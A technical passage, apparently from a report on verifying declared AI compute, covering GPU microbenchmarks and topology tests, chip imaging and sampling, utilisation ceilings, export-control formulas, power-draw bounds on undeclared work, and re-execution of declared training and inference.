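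The verifier also has to confirm that the installed chips are the model the prover claims. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that needs no help from the vendor. A small program measures how long each processor block takes to fetch data from different regions of memory. On NVIDIA's H200, the blocks fall into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's memory takes 31 extra clock cycles. The B200 has two groups of 74 and a delay of 30 cycles, while the older V100 shows no division.

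A full map takes about 2.5 seconds, so the verifier could test all 10,000 chips in the example cluster instead of a sample. Because each processor block has its own row in the map, the test could also reveal an A100 with more than 108 blocks enabled, unless the firmware hides the extra blocks during the test. But the test times only memory, so a chip with faster multipliers and the same memory would pass.

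The map may also help the verifier notice if the prover later swaps a chip. During six hours at full load, the timings for one chip varied by a median of only 0.09 cycles. Alpay and Alpay told two chips apart perfectly by their maps, but the chips were different models. They rely on earlier research for chips of the same model.

### Timing individual instructions

A microbenchmark is a small program that measures one part of a chip. To find how long a multiplication instruction takes, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran issue a long chain of them in which each needs the result of the one before. The chip can't overlap them, so the total time divided by the number of instructions gives the delay of one. To find the highest rate, they issue instructions that don't depend on each other until the matrix units are saturated. They also time memory with chains, in which each fetch returns the address of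 the next, so the chip has to finish one before starting another. A verifier can find the size and speed of each level of memory by repeating this with larger and larger sets of data.

On the B200, the delay was about 11 cycles for every matrix size tested. The largest instruction did 16 times as much arithmetic as the smallest in that time, so a verifier has to try many sizes before drawing conclusions about speed. In the saturated runs, the chip reached 96% to 99% of its theoretical peak, depending on the number format.

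These tests take little chip time, and the verifier can run them on every chip. The main expense is expert labour, because experts must write new programs for each chip generation. The B200, for example, has a dedicated memory for its matrix units that the previous generation's load instructions can't reach. A verifier who reused old programs could miss the chip's fastest way to do a computation, and would miss any fast instruction that a colluding vendor had left out of the manual.

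A more basic problem is that the verifier needs an upper limit on the chip's speed, and a benchmark only shows a speed it can reach. The prover could install firmware that detects the test and lowers the clock speed. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the clock speed independently through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. This would catch a slowed clock, but not arithmetic units that sat idle during the test.

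The verifier should run its own benchmarks, since published results can be wrong. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report 1,513 trillion operations per second for the H200 in bf16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same rate as fp16. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100, for which the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion. The reported rate is therefore 53% higher than the chip should be able to reach.

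### Opening chips and counting the circuits

The most reliable way to establish the most a chip can do is to examine its circuitry. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and reconstructs the circuit from the images. Chipmakers already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. Baker and colleagues propose using this method to establish how many operations a chip can perform per cycle, and measuring its clock speed separately.

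Unlike a benchmark, a count of circuits can give a true upper limit because it includes units that the maker disabled. In an A100, the laboratory would find 128 processor blocks, of which 108 are enabled. At the rated clock, all 128 would give a ceiling of 370 trillion fp16 operations per second. The inspectors also have to trace how the multipliers are connected, because the fast inner-product arrays described in the previous section get almost two useful multiplications out of each multiplier per cycle. The images don't show how fast the prover will run the clock or what firmware it will load.

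Imaging destroys the chip and is slow, since a chip may have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide. Baker and colleagues describe ways to save time, such as using many electron beams at once, scanning only certain components, or taking a different layer from each of many copies. The last method uses up one chip per layer and produces a composite picture, which is adequate for learning a design that all the copies share but could miss a change to one of them. If the vendor hands over its design files, the verifier can check the images against them, but repeating the design software's work may occupy tens of thousands of processor cores.

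### How many chips to open

If the vendor has built extra capacity into every chip, opening one is enough in principle, and opening a few more would guard against laboratory errors. Many more are necessary if the prover has mixed a few altered chips in with ordinary ones.

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the chips are altered and that the verifier picks $n$ at random. The chance that all of them are ordinary is $(1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, this has to be at most 5%:

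$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For $f = 1\%$, the verifier must sample 299 chips, and for small $f$ in general the required sample is about $3/f$. In a cluster of 10,000 chips the number falls to about 294, because the verifier never draws the same chip twice. Sampling that many still destroys about 3% of the cluster. If the laboratory recognises an altered chip only half the time, the required sample doubles to about 600.

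The right value of $f$ depends on how much faster an altered chip could be. A prover who wants extra capacity equal to 10% of the cluster needs many altered chips if each is slightly better than normal, and only a few if each is far better:

| Speed of an altered chip relative to an ordinary one | Share of chips the prover must alter | Random inspections for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
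| 1.5 times | 20% | 14 |
| 2 times | 10% | 29 |
| 10 times | 1.1% | 269 |
| 100 times | 0.1% | 2,965 |

If the advantage is modest, the verifier needs to destroy only a few dozen chips, which an agreement could plausibly require. Opening chips at random would be impractical for a 100-fold advantage, but a chip with that advantage would probably look very different from its neighbours. The verifier could run the timing test on every chip and open any that stand out, along with a smaller random sample in case altered chips pass the test.

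All of this assumes that the verifier chooses the chips, that it chooses them after installation, and that the prover can't replace them beforehand.

### Why the achievable rate is lower than the peak

A chip that can execute 312 trillion operations per second can do so only if the data arrive fast enough. The *roofline model* expresses this with two limits. If a program performs $I$ operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, and the memory can move $B$ bytes per second, then

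$$\text{speed} \le \min(\text{peak rate},\ I \times B).$$

The A100's memory moves 2.039 trillion bytes per second, so its memory and arithmetic limits meet at about 153 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits programs that do fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits the rest.

Consider an A100 that generates text in fp16 for 64 requests at a time. It reads each two-byte weight once and performs 128 operations with it, or 64 operations per byte. Ignoring all other memory traffic, its speed is at most

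$$64 \times 2.039\times10^{12} \approx 130\times10^{12}\ \text{operations per second,}$$

which is 42% of the peak. If the verifier assumed that 100% was possible, an honest operator could explain at most 42% of its chip-hours.

This tighter ceiling is safe only if the batch size, the number of requests processed at a time, is right. With a batch size of 16, the same calculation gives about 10%. A prover who declared 16 but served 64 could finish the declared work in a quarter of the credited time. The verifier therefore has to check the batch size or assume the largest one that fits in the chip's memory. It must also use the least memory traffic the work could require, because a larger on-chip memory may avoid some transfers.

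Large matrix multiplications in training usually perform far more than 153 operations per byte, so the model gives them a utilisation ceiling of 100%. The ceiling for a whole training step is lower if parts of it are limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. If the multiplications in a step would take 100 seconds at peak and the memory-bound parts another 15 seconds, utilisation is at most 100/115, or 87%. If the multiplications reach only 96.5% of peak, as in the B200 benchmarks, the ceiling falls to 84%. A prover could exceed this by running the two kinds of work at the same time, so the verifier has to be confident that they must run in sequence.

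Connections between chips impose a similar limit, which Li and colleagues add to the roofline for clusters. If a program does too little arithmetic for each byte it sends to other chips, the network limits its speed. For a common operation that combines results from all the chips, they report scaling efficiencies of 87% to 93% on a server with eight H100s. Efficiency was highest for large messages.

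The roofline model leaves out many causes of delay, and Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran criticise such models for oversimplifying. This matters less to a verifier than to an engineer, because omitting a delay can only make the ceiling too high.

### Published utilisation figures

Published results for real workloads are mostly well below these theoretical limits. Baker and colleagues describe 50% as common in training, but that figure comes from a 2024 source and is not the highest achieved, so a determined prover may do better.

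For inference, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured the share of memory bandwidth that two language models used with 32 requests at a time. The highest figures were 76% on the H200 and 72% on the B200, both in fp16. The share of peak arithmetic was lower. Their B200 processed about 56,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model, which, at two operations per parameter per token, is roughly 40% of the fp16 rate they measured for the chip.

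The same arithmetic can expose impossible claims. In another test, they list 734,000 tokens per second for Mixtral-8x7B, a model that uses about 13 billion parameters per token. That speed would require about five times the 8-bit rate they measured on the same chip. The figure seems to come from dividing all the tokens in the batch by a latency too short for processing them all. A verifier who accepted it would set the ceiling much too high.

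In monitoring software, "utilisation" more loosely means the share of time the chip was running any program. Alpay and Alpay report a median of 100% in this sense for their six-hour test. A chip can show 100% by this measure while its MFU is 40%, and a verifier who confused the two would reject most honest operators.

### Two official yardsticks

Governments already use formulas to rate chips and estimate training compute. US export controls use *total processing performance* (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

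$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length},$$

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions, and the 2 converts multiply-adds into operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. A TPP of 4,800 is enough for a data-centre chip to fall under the strictest controls, and smaller values can be enough if the chip packs a lot of performance into a small area. As of August 2026, exporters still have to state the total TPP of AI chips in their Bureau of Industry and Security licence applications.

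TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by their bit length, which largely cancels the advantage of short formats. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 in fp16 (312 × 16), and the same in int8 and int4. Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 in fp16 and 140,000 in its 4-bit format, so switching to the 4-bit format multiplies its TPP by 2.2 but its operations per second by 8.75. TPP is therefore a good measure of how much hidden work a chip could do only if a 4-bit operation is worth a quarter of a 16-bit one.

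For chips that can skip zeros, the rule counts only the rate for dense matrices. This avoids counting multiplications the chip never performs, but it also leaves out the time a prover could save by running sparse work.

This measure could greatly understate the real capacity of an unusual chip. An array for fast inner products would score only a little over half its useful rate if the assessor counted physical multipliers. A chip with a model's weights in its wiring has few multipliers to count, and an analogue chip has no obvious bit length. The rule covers application-specific chips and processors that compute in memory, but that doesn't settle what number to enter for them. The rule also takes the rate from the highest claim in the manufacturer's documents, which would not help against a colluding vendor.

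According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), US officials concluded that composite theoretical performance, the measure then in use, had not kept up with changes in computer architecture. The measure treated machines built from cheap microprocessors as equivalent to specially built vector computers, which were more important for national security.

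The European Commission's hardware-based formula, $C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$, estimates the compute used for a training run rather than rating the chip. If the developer used several kinds of chip, $H$ is their average peak rate, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

With an unusual chip, the peak rate is the weak point. If the true rate is three times the figure the developer enters, the estimate will be three times too low. But the European Commission also allows a method that doesn't depend on the hardware. For many large language models, training takes about

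$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A verifier can use the two methods together to calculate the utilisation. If the example cluster spent its month training a model with 100 billion parameters on 5.4 trillion tokens, the second method gives $3.2\times10^{24}$ operations. The cluster's fp16 ceiling was $8.1\times10^{24}$, so utilisation must have been 40%. A result above the roofline ceiling would suggest that the chips are faster than the verifier believed. A careful prover would avoid this by declaring only as much work as ordinary chips could have done.

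Declarations in the European Commission's format would also omit much of an honest developer's work. The guidelines let developers leave out model evaluations, failed experiments in generating data, exploratory research, and the training of auxiliary models. These all use chip-hours, so compute accounting would need a fuller declaration.

### A ceiling that is too high or too low

Suppose an honest operator trains at 50% utilisation. If the verifier sets its ceiling at the 96% from the B200 benchmarks, the operator's declared work leaves 48% of its chip-hours unexplained. A ceiling of 84%, from the training example, leaves 40% unexplained. A ceiling of 50% leaves none, but an operator that secretly reaches 65% can then use 23% of its chip-hours for undeclared work.

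Baker and colleagues would use the best utilisation achievable in practice as the ceiling. The best results on similar workloads and clusters, including private data from AI companies, could give a rough estimate, and theoretical models of the workload could refine it. The researchers expect significant error bars to remain, and list the problem among the open research challenges for verification.

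Verifiers would also watch the chip's power draw and data traffic for unexpected patterns. A prover who trains more efficiently than the estimated maximum allows may have to change the algorithm, and that change might show up in these measurements. This monitoring makes a low estimate less risky, though a better circuit could speed up the same algorithm without obviously changing its pattern.

Baker and colleagues propose giving honest operators technical help, but this could transfer technology to a possible rival. They reply that the gain is limited, because a developer already getting 50% of the maximum output can at most double it. Some governments may still not accept doubling a rival's training capacity. Help also narrows the efficiency gap only by making honest operators faster, and it doesn't affect what a prover with special hardware can hide.

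Some operators will have good reasons to run their chips below the maximum. A service that must answer quickly may process only a few requests at a time, although larger batches would use the chips better. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could confirm an operator's claim to run such a service by measuring, from the customer's side, how fast the answers arrive.

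## Bounding undeclared work from power draw

A verifier who has an upper limit on a chip's speed can calculate the most work the chip could have done in a month, but not how much it did. The verifier could try to narrow this down by measuring power draw, because every operation uses energy and a meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on anything inside the prover's chip. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that if an A100's declared work runs in fp16, a verifier using only the meter could not rule out undeclared work of up to 1.16 times the chip's entire fp16 capacity. Further checks reduce this to 0.059 times that capacity, but one of them depends on a measurement that nobody can yet make reliably.

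The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, that the meter is accurate, and that the prover can't tamper with the meter. The prover controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and what the chip does when idle.

### Energy per operation

The analysis starts from a simple equation for a chip's power draw:

$$P = rF + P_0$$

Here $P$ is the power in watts, $F$ the number of operations per second, and $r$ the energy that each operation adds. The overhead $P_0$ is the power the chip draws whether or not it is computing, for example through leakage current. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. At 1 pJ each, a trillion operations per second draw one watt.

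If $r$ and $P_0$ were constants, the verifier could read the power and solve for $F$. But $r$ depends on what the chip is doing. Digital circuits use energy mainly when their wires switch between 0 and 1, so

$$r = \frac{\alpha\, C\, V^2}{N},$$

where $C$ is the capacitance of the circuit (the charge it takes to raise its wires by one volt), $\alpha$ the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, $V$ the supply voltage, and $N$ the number of operations completed per cycle. The clock speed cancels out, because a circuit that runs twice as fast at the same voltage does twice as much work for twice the power. It still has an indirect effect, since chips need a higher voltage to run at a faster clock.

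The prover can lower $r$ by using a shorter number format, by keeping data on the chip, or by choosing a clock setting with a lower voltage. The values being multiplied also affect $r$, since multiplying zeros switches far fewer transistors than multiplying inputs whose bits keep flipping.

A meter on the supply cable shows only the total power, and measuring for longer doesn't help the verifier separate $r$ from $F$. Random errors in the meter average out over time, but a prover can keep its energy per operation low all month.

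### An energy limit and a time limit

The verifier can still put a limit on hidden work if it knows the range within which each unknown lies. Let $F$ now stand for the chip's peak rate in the declared format, and let $h$ be the share of that peak that the declared work uses on average. Each declared operation costs between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$, and the overhead lies between $P_{\text{low}}$ and $P_{\text{high}}$. The most power that an honest prover could draw is then

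$$r_{\text{high}}\,hF + P_{\text{high}}.$$

The verifier has no grounds for complaint below this level. A cheating prover would do the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and use the savings for $X$ hidden operations per second, each of which costs at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$. Its power draw would be

$$r_{\text{low}}\,hF + P_{\text{low}} + r_{\text{hidden}}X.$$

To avoid an alarm, the second expression must not exceed the first. Solving for $X$ as a fraction of the peak rate gives the energy limit:

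$$\frac{X}{F} \le sh + b, \qquad s = \frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}, \qquad b = \frac{P_{\text{high}} - P_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}F}.$$

This limit rises with $h$, because more declared work can hide more undeclared work. Re-running the declared work can narrow the range in the numerator of $s$, but it gives the verifier no information about $r_{\text{hidden}}$, because the verifier doesn't know what the undeclared work is.

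Hidden work also takes time. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share $h$ of the period, which leaves at most $1-h$. If the hidden work runs in a format that is $\gamma$ times as fast as the declared one, the time limit is

$$\frac{X}{F} \le \gamma(1-h).$$

This one falls as $h$ rises. The hidden-work bound for a given $h$ is the smaller of the two limits. Since the prover decides how much work to declare, the verifier has to assume the worst value of $h$, which is where the two limits cross:

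$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

If $b$ is larger than $\gamma$, the time limit applies throughout and $\beta^*$ is $\gamma$. The bound can exceed 1 because it expresses hidden operations as a fraction of the chip's capacity in the declared format, and the hidden work may use a faster format.

The bound holds as long as each hidden operation adds at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$ joules, however the chip performs it. The linear equation for power doesn't have to hold across all workloads.

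### Measurements on an A100

Most of the inputs to the bound come from three experiments on a single A100, which read energy from the chip's built-in counter.

In the first experiment, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices 2,048 elements wide and divided the energy used by the known number of operations. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of input. For the data locations, they either reused one set of matrices that mostly fitted in the chip's cache or rotated through eight sets that didn't. The inputs ranged from all zeros, through random numbers, to a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns designed to flip every bit from one input to the next. Int8 with zeros used the least energy, at 0.786 pJ per operation, and fp32 with the checkerboard used the most, at 19.5 pJ.

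To separate the factors, they varied one while holding the other two fixed:

| Factor | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values of the inputs | 1.88 | Measured |
| Location of the data | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold range across all 60 combinations, so they act almost independently. A separate test that varied only the input values in fp16 gave a factor of 1.83. The effect of data location would probably be much larger for a chip generating text for one user at a time.

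The computing facility didn't allow the researchers to set the clock, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz throughout. They therefore assume that the voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of $(1.1/0.9)^2 \approx 1.5$.

The number format has by far the largest effect, and a verifier that can't check it would have to allow for a 25-fold range in the energy used by declared work. The main calculation assumes that the verifier has confirmed fp16, and it uses the lowest and highest fp16 measurements, 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, as $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$.

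In the second experiment, the researchers measured overhead, the chip's power draw with no declared work running, in five states from completely cold to just after a heavy computation. The lowest reading was 62.9 W and the highest 96.2 W. The high reading fell to 76.5 W within a few seconds, but they kept the peak because a prover could leave the chip in that state and the meter wouldn't show it. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction, the range was 59.8 to 101.0 W, a width of 41.2 W.

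The third experiment measured how much energy hidden work adds. In each ten-second window, the chip spent about three seconds on a fixed amount of declared fp16 work and up to 4.8 seconds on extra multiplications of zeros, and was idle for the rest. Total energy rose almost exactly linearly with the number of extra operations, by 0.53 pJ per int8 operation and 0.77 pJ per fp16 operation. The calculation conservatively uses the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ.

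It would have been simpler to run the int8 multiplications alone and divide the energy by the number of operations, but this would have given about 0.79 pJ. The higher figure charges each hidden operation for a share of the baseline power, which the chip would have drawn anyway. It would have produced a $\beta^*$ of about 0.92 and so understated what a prover could hide. (Averages of this kind are fine for the declared work, because the bound depends only on the difference between two of them and the baseline cancels.)

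### How the bound comes to 1.16

The remaining inputs are the A100's published fp16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second, and the fact that its int8 peak is twice as high, so $\gamma = 2$. The calculation is then

$$s = \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2\ \text{W}}{0.51\ \text{pJ} \times 312\times10^{12}\ \text{per second}} \approx 0.26,$$

$$\beta^* = 2 \times \frac{2.14 + 0.26}{2.14 + 2} \approx 1.16, \qquad h^* = \frac{2 - 0.26}{2.14 + 2} \approx 0.42.$$

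When $h$ is 0.42, the declared work averages 131 trillion operations per second. The verifier has to allow 2.19 pJ for each operation, but the cheating prover uses only 1.10 pJ, which frees 143 W. The uncertain overhead frees another 41 W. At 0.51 pJ per hidden operation, the combined 184 W is enough for 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the fp16 peak. The chip has just enough time for them, since running at the int8 peak of 624 trillion operations per second for the remaining 58% of the time also averages about 361 trillion.

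If the hidden work also had to use fp16, each operation would use more energy and the chip would complete fewer of them in the free time, so the bound would fall to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable when the concern is a secret frontier training run, because they don't consider int8 training a practical way to build such a model. The argument is weaker for newer chips such as Rubin, for which NVIDIA advertises a 4-bit training format.

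The upper limit of 1.16 may be unreachable, because it assumes that the prover can combine the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work. The researchers showed on a real A100 that undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's fp16 capacity could pass the energy check.

Using published peak rates is also generous to the prover, because the researchers' own programs reached only 247 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 308 trillion in int8. With these measured rates, the bound is 0.91 of the fp16 peak, or about 225 trillion hidden operations per second, compared with 361 trillion in the headline case. A verifier shouldn't rely on the lower number, because a prover with better software could probably get much closer to the published int8 peak.

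### What each further check contributes

A verifier would usually have more than a power meter and a confirmed number format. The table shows how the bound falls as the verifier learns more. Each row adds to the information in the row above it.

| What the verifier adds | Main condition | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and confirmed fp16 format | The declared work ran as declared | 1.16 |
| Re-execution, with the clock unobserved | The verifier measures energy at its own clock speed | About 1 |
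| Observation of the clock | Reference and prover chips differ by no more than 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
| A restriction on the type of hidden work | Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured transformer workloads | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for overhead | The chip was in use throughout the period | 0.059 |

#### Re-execution and the unseen clock

The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own chips to measure how much energy that work takes with the actual data. The prover can then no longer run low-energy data while the verifier allows for high-energy data. In principle, this narrows the range of 1.10–2.19 pJ to any remaining difference between the two parties' hardware.

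The difficulty is that the verifier measures this energy at its own clock speed. Suppose the declared work costs 2.19 pJ per operation on the verifier's chips, and the prover runs it at a slower clock and a lower voltage for two thirds of that, or 1.46 pJ. The meter on the prover's chip can't reveal the change, because the prover fills the gap of 0.73 pJ with hidden work. Using that gap in the formula gives

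$$s = \frac{0.73}{0.51} \approx 1.43, \qquad \beta^* = 2 \times \frac{1.43 + 0.26}{1.43 + 2} \approx 0.99.$$

Re-execution alone therefore lowers the bound only from 1.16 to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues list three ways to establish the clock speed: trustworthy reports from the chip, a rule that fixes the clock across the facility, or an antenna that picks up the chip's emissions at the clock frequency. Once the verifier knows the clock speed, it can look up the voltage in the chip's specifications. None of the three methods is ready for use against an uncooperative operator.

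If the clock were known, the remaining gap would depend on how similar the chips are. The researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, and the results agreed to within 2–3%, or 0.02 to 0.04 pJ. They assume a gap of 0.05 pJ to allow for further differences, which gives a bound of 0.34. For chips from different manufacturers, they try a gap of 0.2 pJ, which raises the bound to 0.54. Even a perfect match would leave a bound of 0.26, all from uncertainty about the overhead.

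#### Restricting the hidden work

The largest proportional reduction in the bound comes from assuming that the prover wants its hidden work to be useful. The floor of 0.51 pJ per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. To estimate how much energy useful work might take, Kimpson and colleagues converted most of the arithmetic in one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, to int8 and ran the layer on real text. The two configurations they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation. With a floor of 2.53 pJ, the lower confidence limit for the more efficient configuration, each joule could power only a fifth as many hidden operations, and the bound falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

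This assumption would help even a verifier that could not re-run the work or observe the clock. Applying it directly to the headline case reduces the bound from 1.16 to about 0.40.

But 2.53 pJ isn't a minimum for all useful computation, and the researchers don't present it as one. It is more than the most energy-intensive fp16 multiplications used in the first experiment, even though most of the arithmetic behind it was in int8. This suggests that much of the energy went to other work, such as moving data or converting between formats, and better software might avoid some of that. If a prover could reduce the energy to 1 pJ, the bound would be 0.18 instead of 0.071. An agreement that relied on 0.071 would need much broader evidence about how much energy useful work requires.

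#### Narrowing the overhead

The lowest overhead reading came from a cold chip that had not yet run a program. A chip that does hidden work after declared work is never in that state. If the verifier counts only readings taken with a program and its data loaded, the range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W and the bound falls to 0.059. About 70% of the remaining bound comes from the overhead. A trusted measurement of the overhead would reduce the bound to 0.030, and the meter's error would account for much of what is left.

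Meter placement therefore has a large effect on the bound of 0.34, which would rise by about 0.06 with each additional 10 W of uncertainty per chip. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters can measure an entire data centre, but that the verifier must then estimate and subtract the power used by ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids this, but may require changing the servers to fit a device between the power supply and each of thousands of chips. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

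### If the prover's chip is better than an A100

These results are for a prover with an ordinary A100. The same formulas apply if the prover's chips look like A100s but are secretly faster or use less energy, while the verifier still uses the A100's figures. The table starts from the headline case and applies the advantage to both declared and hidden work.

| Size of the advantage | Less energy per operation only | Faster only | Both |
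|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 2.4 | 19 |

If a chip uses less energy but is no faster, it soon runs out of time for hidden work, so the bound can't exceed 2. If it is faster but no more efficient, the energy limit keeps the bound from exceeding 2.4. If it is both faster and more efficient, neither limit holds, and the bound grows roughly in proportion to the improvement. A verifier that has firmly established either the peak speed or the minimum energy per operation is therefore partly protected against a mistake about the other, although a bound of 2 is far too loose to be useful by itself.

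The lower rows of the earlier table are more fragile because they depend on the reference chip using almost the same energy as the prover's chip. If the prover's chip needs only half the energy, the gap could be as much as 1.1 pJ instead of the assumed 0.05 pJ, and the bound returns to about 1.5 even with the clock observed and the declared work re-run.

A verifier might still notice such a chip if the prover ran only the declared work on it, because its power draw would be too low for that work. A prover that used the saved power for hidden work would draw a normal amount. The energy test flags only readings that are too high, so an agreement should probably treat unusually low readings as a reason to inspect the chips too.

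### Weak points in the measurements

The 1.16 is meant as a safe upper limit, but it may be too low. The range for declared work comes from measurements in which the clock hardly changed, so it leaves out most of the energy saved by lowering the voltage. The formula would give about 1.3 if the assumed factor of 1.5 reduced only $r_{\text{low}}$, and about 1.5 if it also reduced the energy per hidden operation. The true figure is probably somewhat lower than these, because a slower clock also leaves less time for hidden work.

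The top of the range has a similar problem. With the most energy-intensive inputs, the chip reached its power cap, which held down the measured energy. Kimpson and colleagues call this conservative, but the bound increases with $r_{\text{high}}$. If an honest operator could raise the cap and draw more power, the verifier would have to allow for that, which would give a cheating prover more to exploit.

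The readings came from the chip's own energy counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in an inspection. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100. The 5% allowance comes from NVIDIA's documentation for the power readings of much older chips. An external meter would have its own calibration error, and its readings would include losses in the power supply.

Other choices make the bound too high, such as using zeros for the hidden work and assuming that the prover gets every advantage at once. It is hard to say whether the errors make the bound too high or too low overall. A verifier could use the same formula for each new chip, but would have to repeat the measurements to replace the value of 1.16.

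There is also no bound yet for a group of chips. A prover with several chips can choose how to divide the declared work between them, and could, for instance, leave each one at the utilisation that hides the most undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to account for this choice, so multiplying the figure for one chip by the number of chips in a cluster gives only a rough estimate.

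### Known and unknown workloads

A year before these measurements, Baker and colleagues were more hopeful about power draw and thought it might be possible to model how many operations a chip performs per joule "with small error bars, for any given workload". Baker is an author of both papers. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because the A100 results are very regular when the workload, chip and clock speed are known. Chips of the same model agree to within a few per cent, and energy rises linearly with the amount of work.

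But a verifier looking for undeclared work isn't given the workload. Baker and colleagues say one way to build the model is to assume that the operator gets as many operations per second as it can within its power and temperature limits. An honest operator would usually try to do this, but a cheating one might choose settings that reduce the energy its declared work uses, because it needs a large gap between the energy the verifier expects and the energy it spends. The small error bars are therefore realistic only for work that the verifier can identify and re-run.

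Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the A100 measurements or a critical reply to them. Two later papers by members of the same group refer to the result but do not replicate it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states that total energy limits computation "only weakly against an adversary". *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is more positive, describing the bound as tightening "sharply" once the verifier can re-run the declared work, though this is true only if the verifier can also observe the clock.

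Both of these papers are about identifying what kind of work a chip is doing rather than how much, which seems easier to do from electrical measurements. The bound uses only total energy, but the pattern of power over time contains other information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when the operator did not try to disguise the work. Their method deliberately ignores the overall size of the signal, and the probe can't measure a steady current at all. The method could reveal that a chip was training a model when the prover had declared inference, but not how many operations the training took.

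## Re-running declared work and comparing physical traces

A power reading is much more informative if the verifier knows what the chip was supposed to be doing. The verifier can check this by re-running a sample of the declared work on its own chips. Re-running the work confirms that it produces the declared results and gives the verifier its own measurement of the time and energy it takes. Small differences in the results can also reveal that the prover used a different number format from the one it declared. But the verifier's run can't show how fast the prover's chips were, so the verifier also needs traces recorded at the prover's site, such as power draw, chip counters and network traffic.

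### How re-execution works

The prover first commits to its records by saving them as the work runs and giving the verifier a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short string that anyone with the file can calculate. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the prover can't alter its records later without being detected. The hashes don't reveal the records' contents to the verifier. For training, the records are the code, the data, the random seeds and regular *checkpoints* (snapshots of the model's parameters). For inference, they are the requests, the outputs and the settings that produced them.

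Once it has the hashes, the verifier picks segments at random, so the prover doesn't know in advance which records will be checked. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints for training, and a sample of requests for inference. If 10% of the segments were false, the verifier would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them in 29 checks, by the same arithmetic as for opening chips.

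The verifier re-runs each chosen segment on reference hardware, in a small cluster that both sides guard so that the prover's model doesn't leak. It starts from the prover's checkpoint, which keeps small numerical differences from building up over the whole run. Then it compares the results with the prover's and records how much time and energy the segment took.

Suppose the operator of the example cluster declares $3.2\times10^{24}$ operations and claims 40% utilisation. A thousandth of this run should then take 7,200 chip-hours. If it takes 5,200 on the verifier's A100s, the verifier has measured, rather than assumed, that utilisation can reach 55%. The declared work may therefore leave 27% of the cluster's time unexplained.

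The verifier needs to correct the measurement for cluster size, because a small cluster usually loses less time to communication between chips than a cluster of 10,000. The measurement also depends on the code, and a prover could submit a slow program but run a fast one that gives the same results. Baker and colleagues suggest that provers may have to submit two versions, one written for inspection and one that runs at the claimed original speed. The prover has a reason to slow the second version too, so the verifier should also time the fastest program its own engineers can write.

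Checking the results of inference is cheaper than repeating it. A verifier who already has the finished answer can process all its tokens at once, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating them one by one, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. This shortcut doesn't measure the time or energy of the original job. For that, the verifier has to generate the text token by token at the declared batch size. (The energy figure feeds into the bound from the previous section, where it helps most if the verifier also knows the prover's clock speed.)

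### Why honest results differ

Two honest runs of the same program often give slightly different numbers. A computer rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which it adds. In fp16, the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 2,048 is 2, and adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. Therefore

$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

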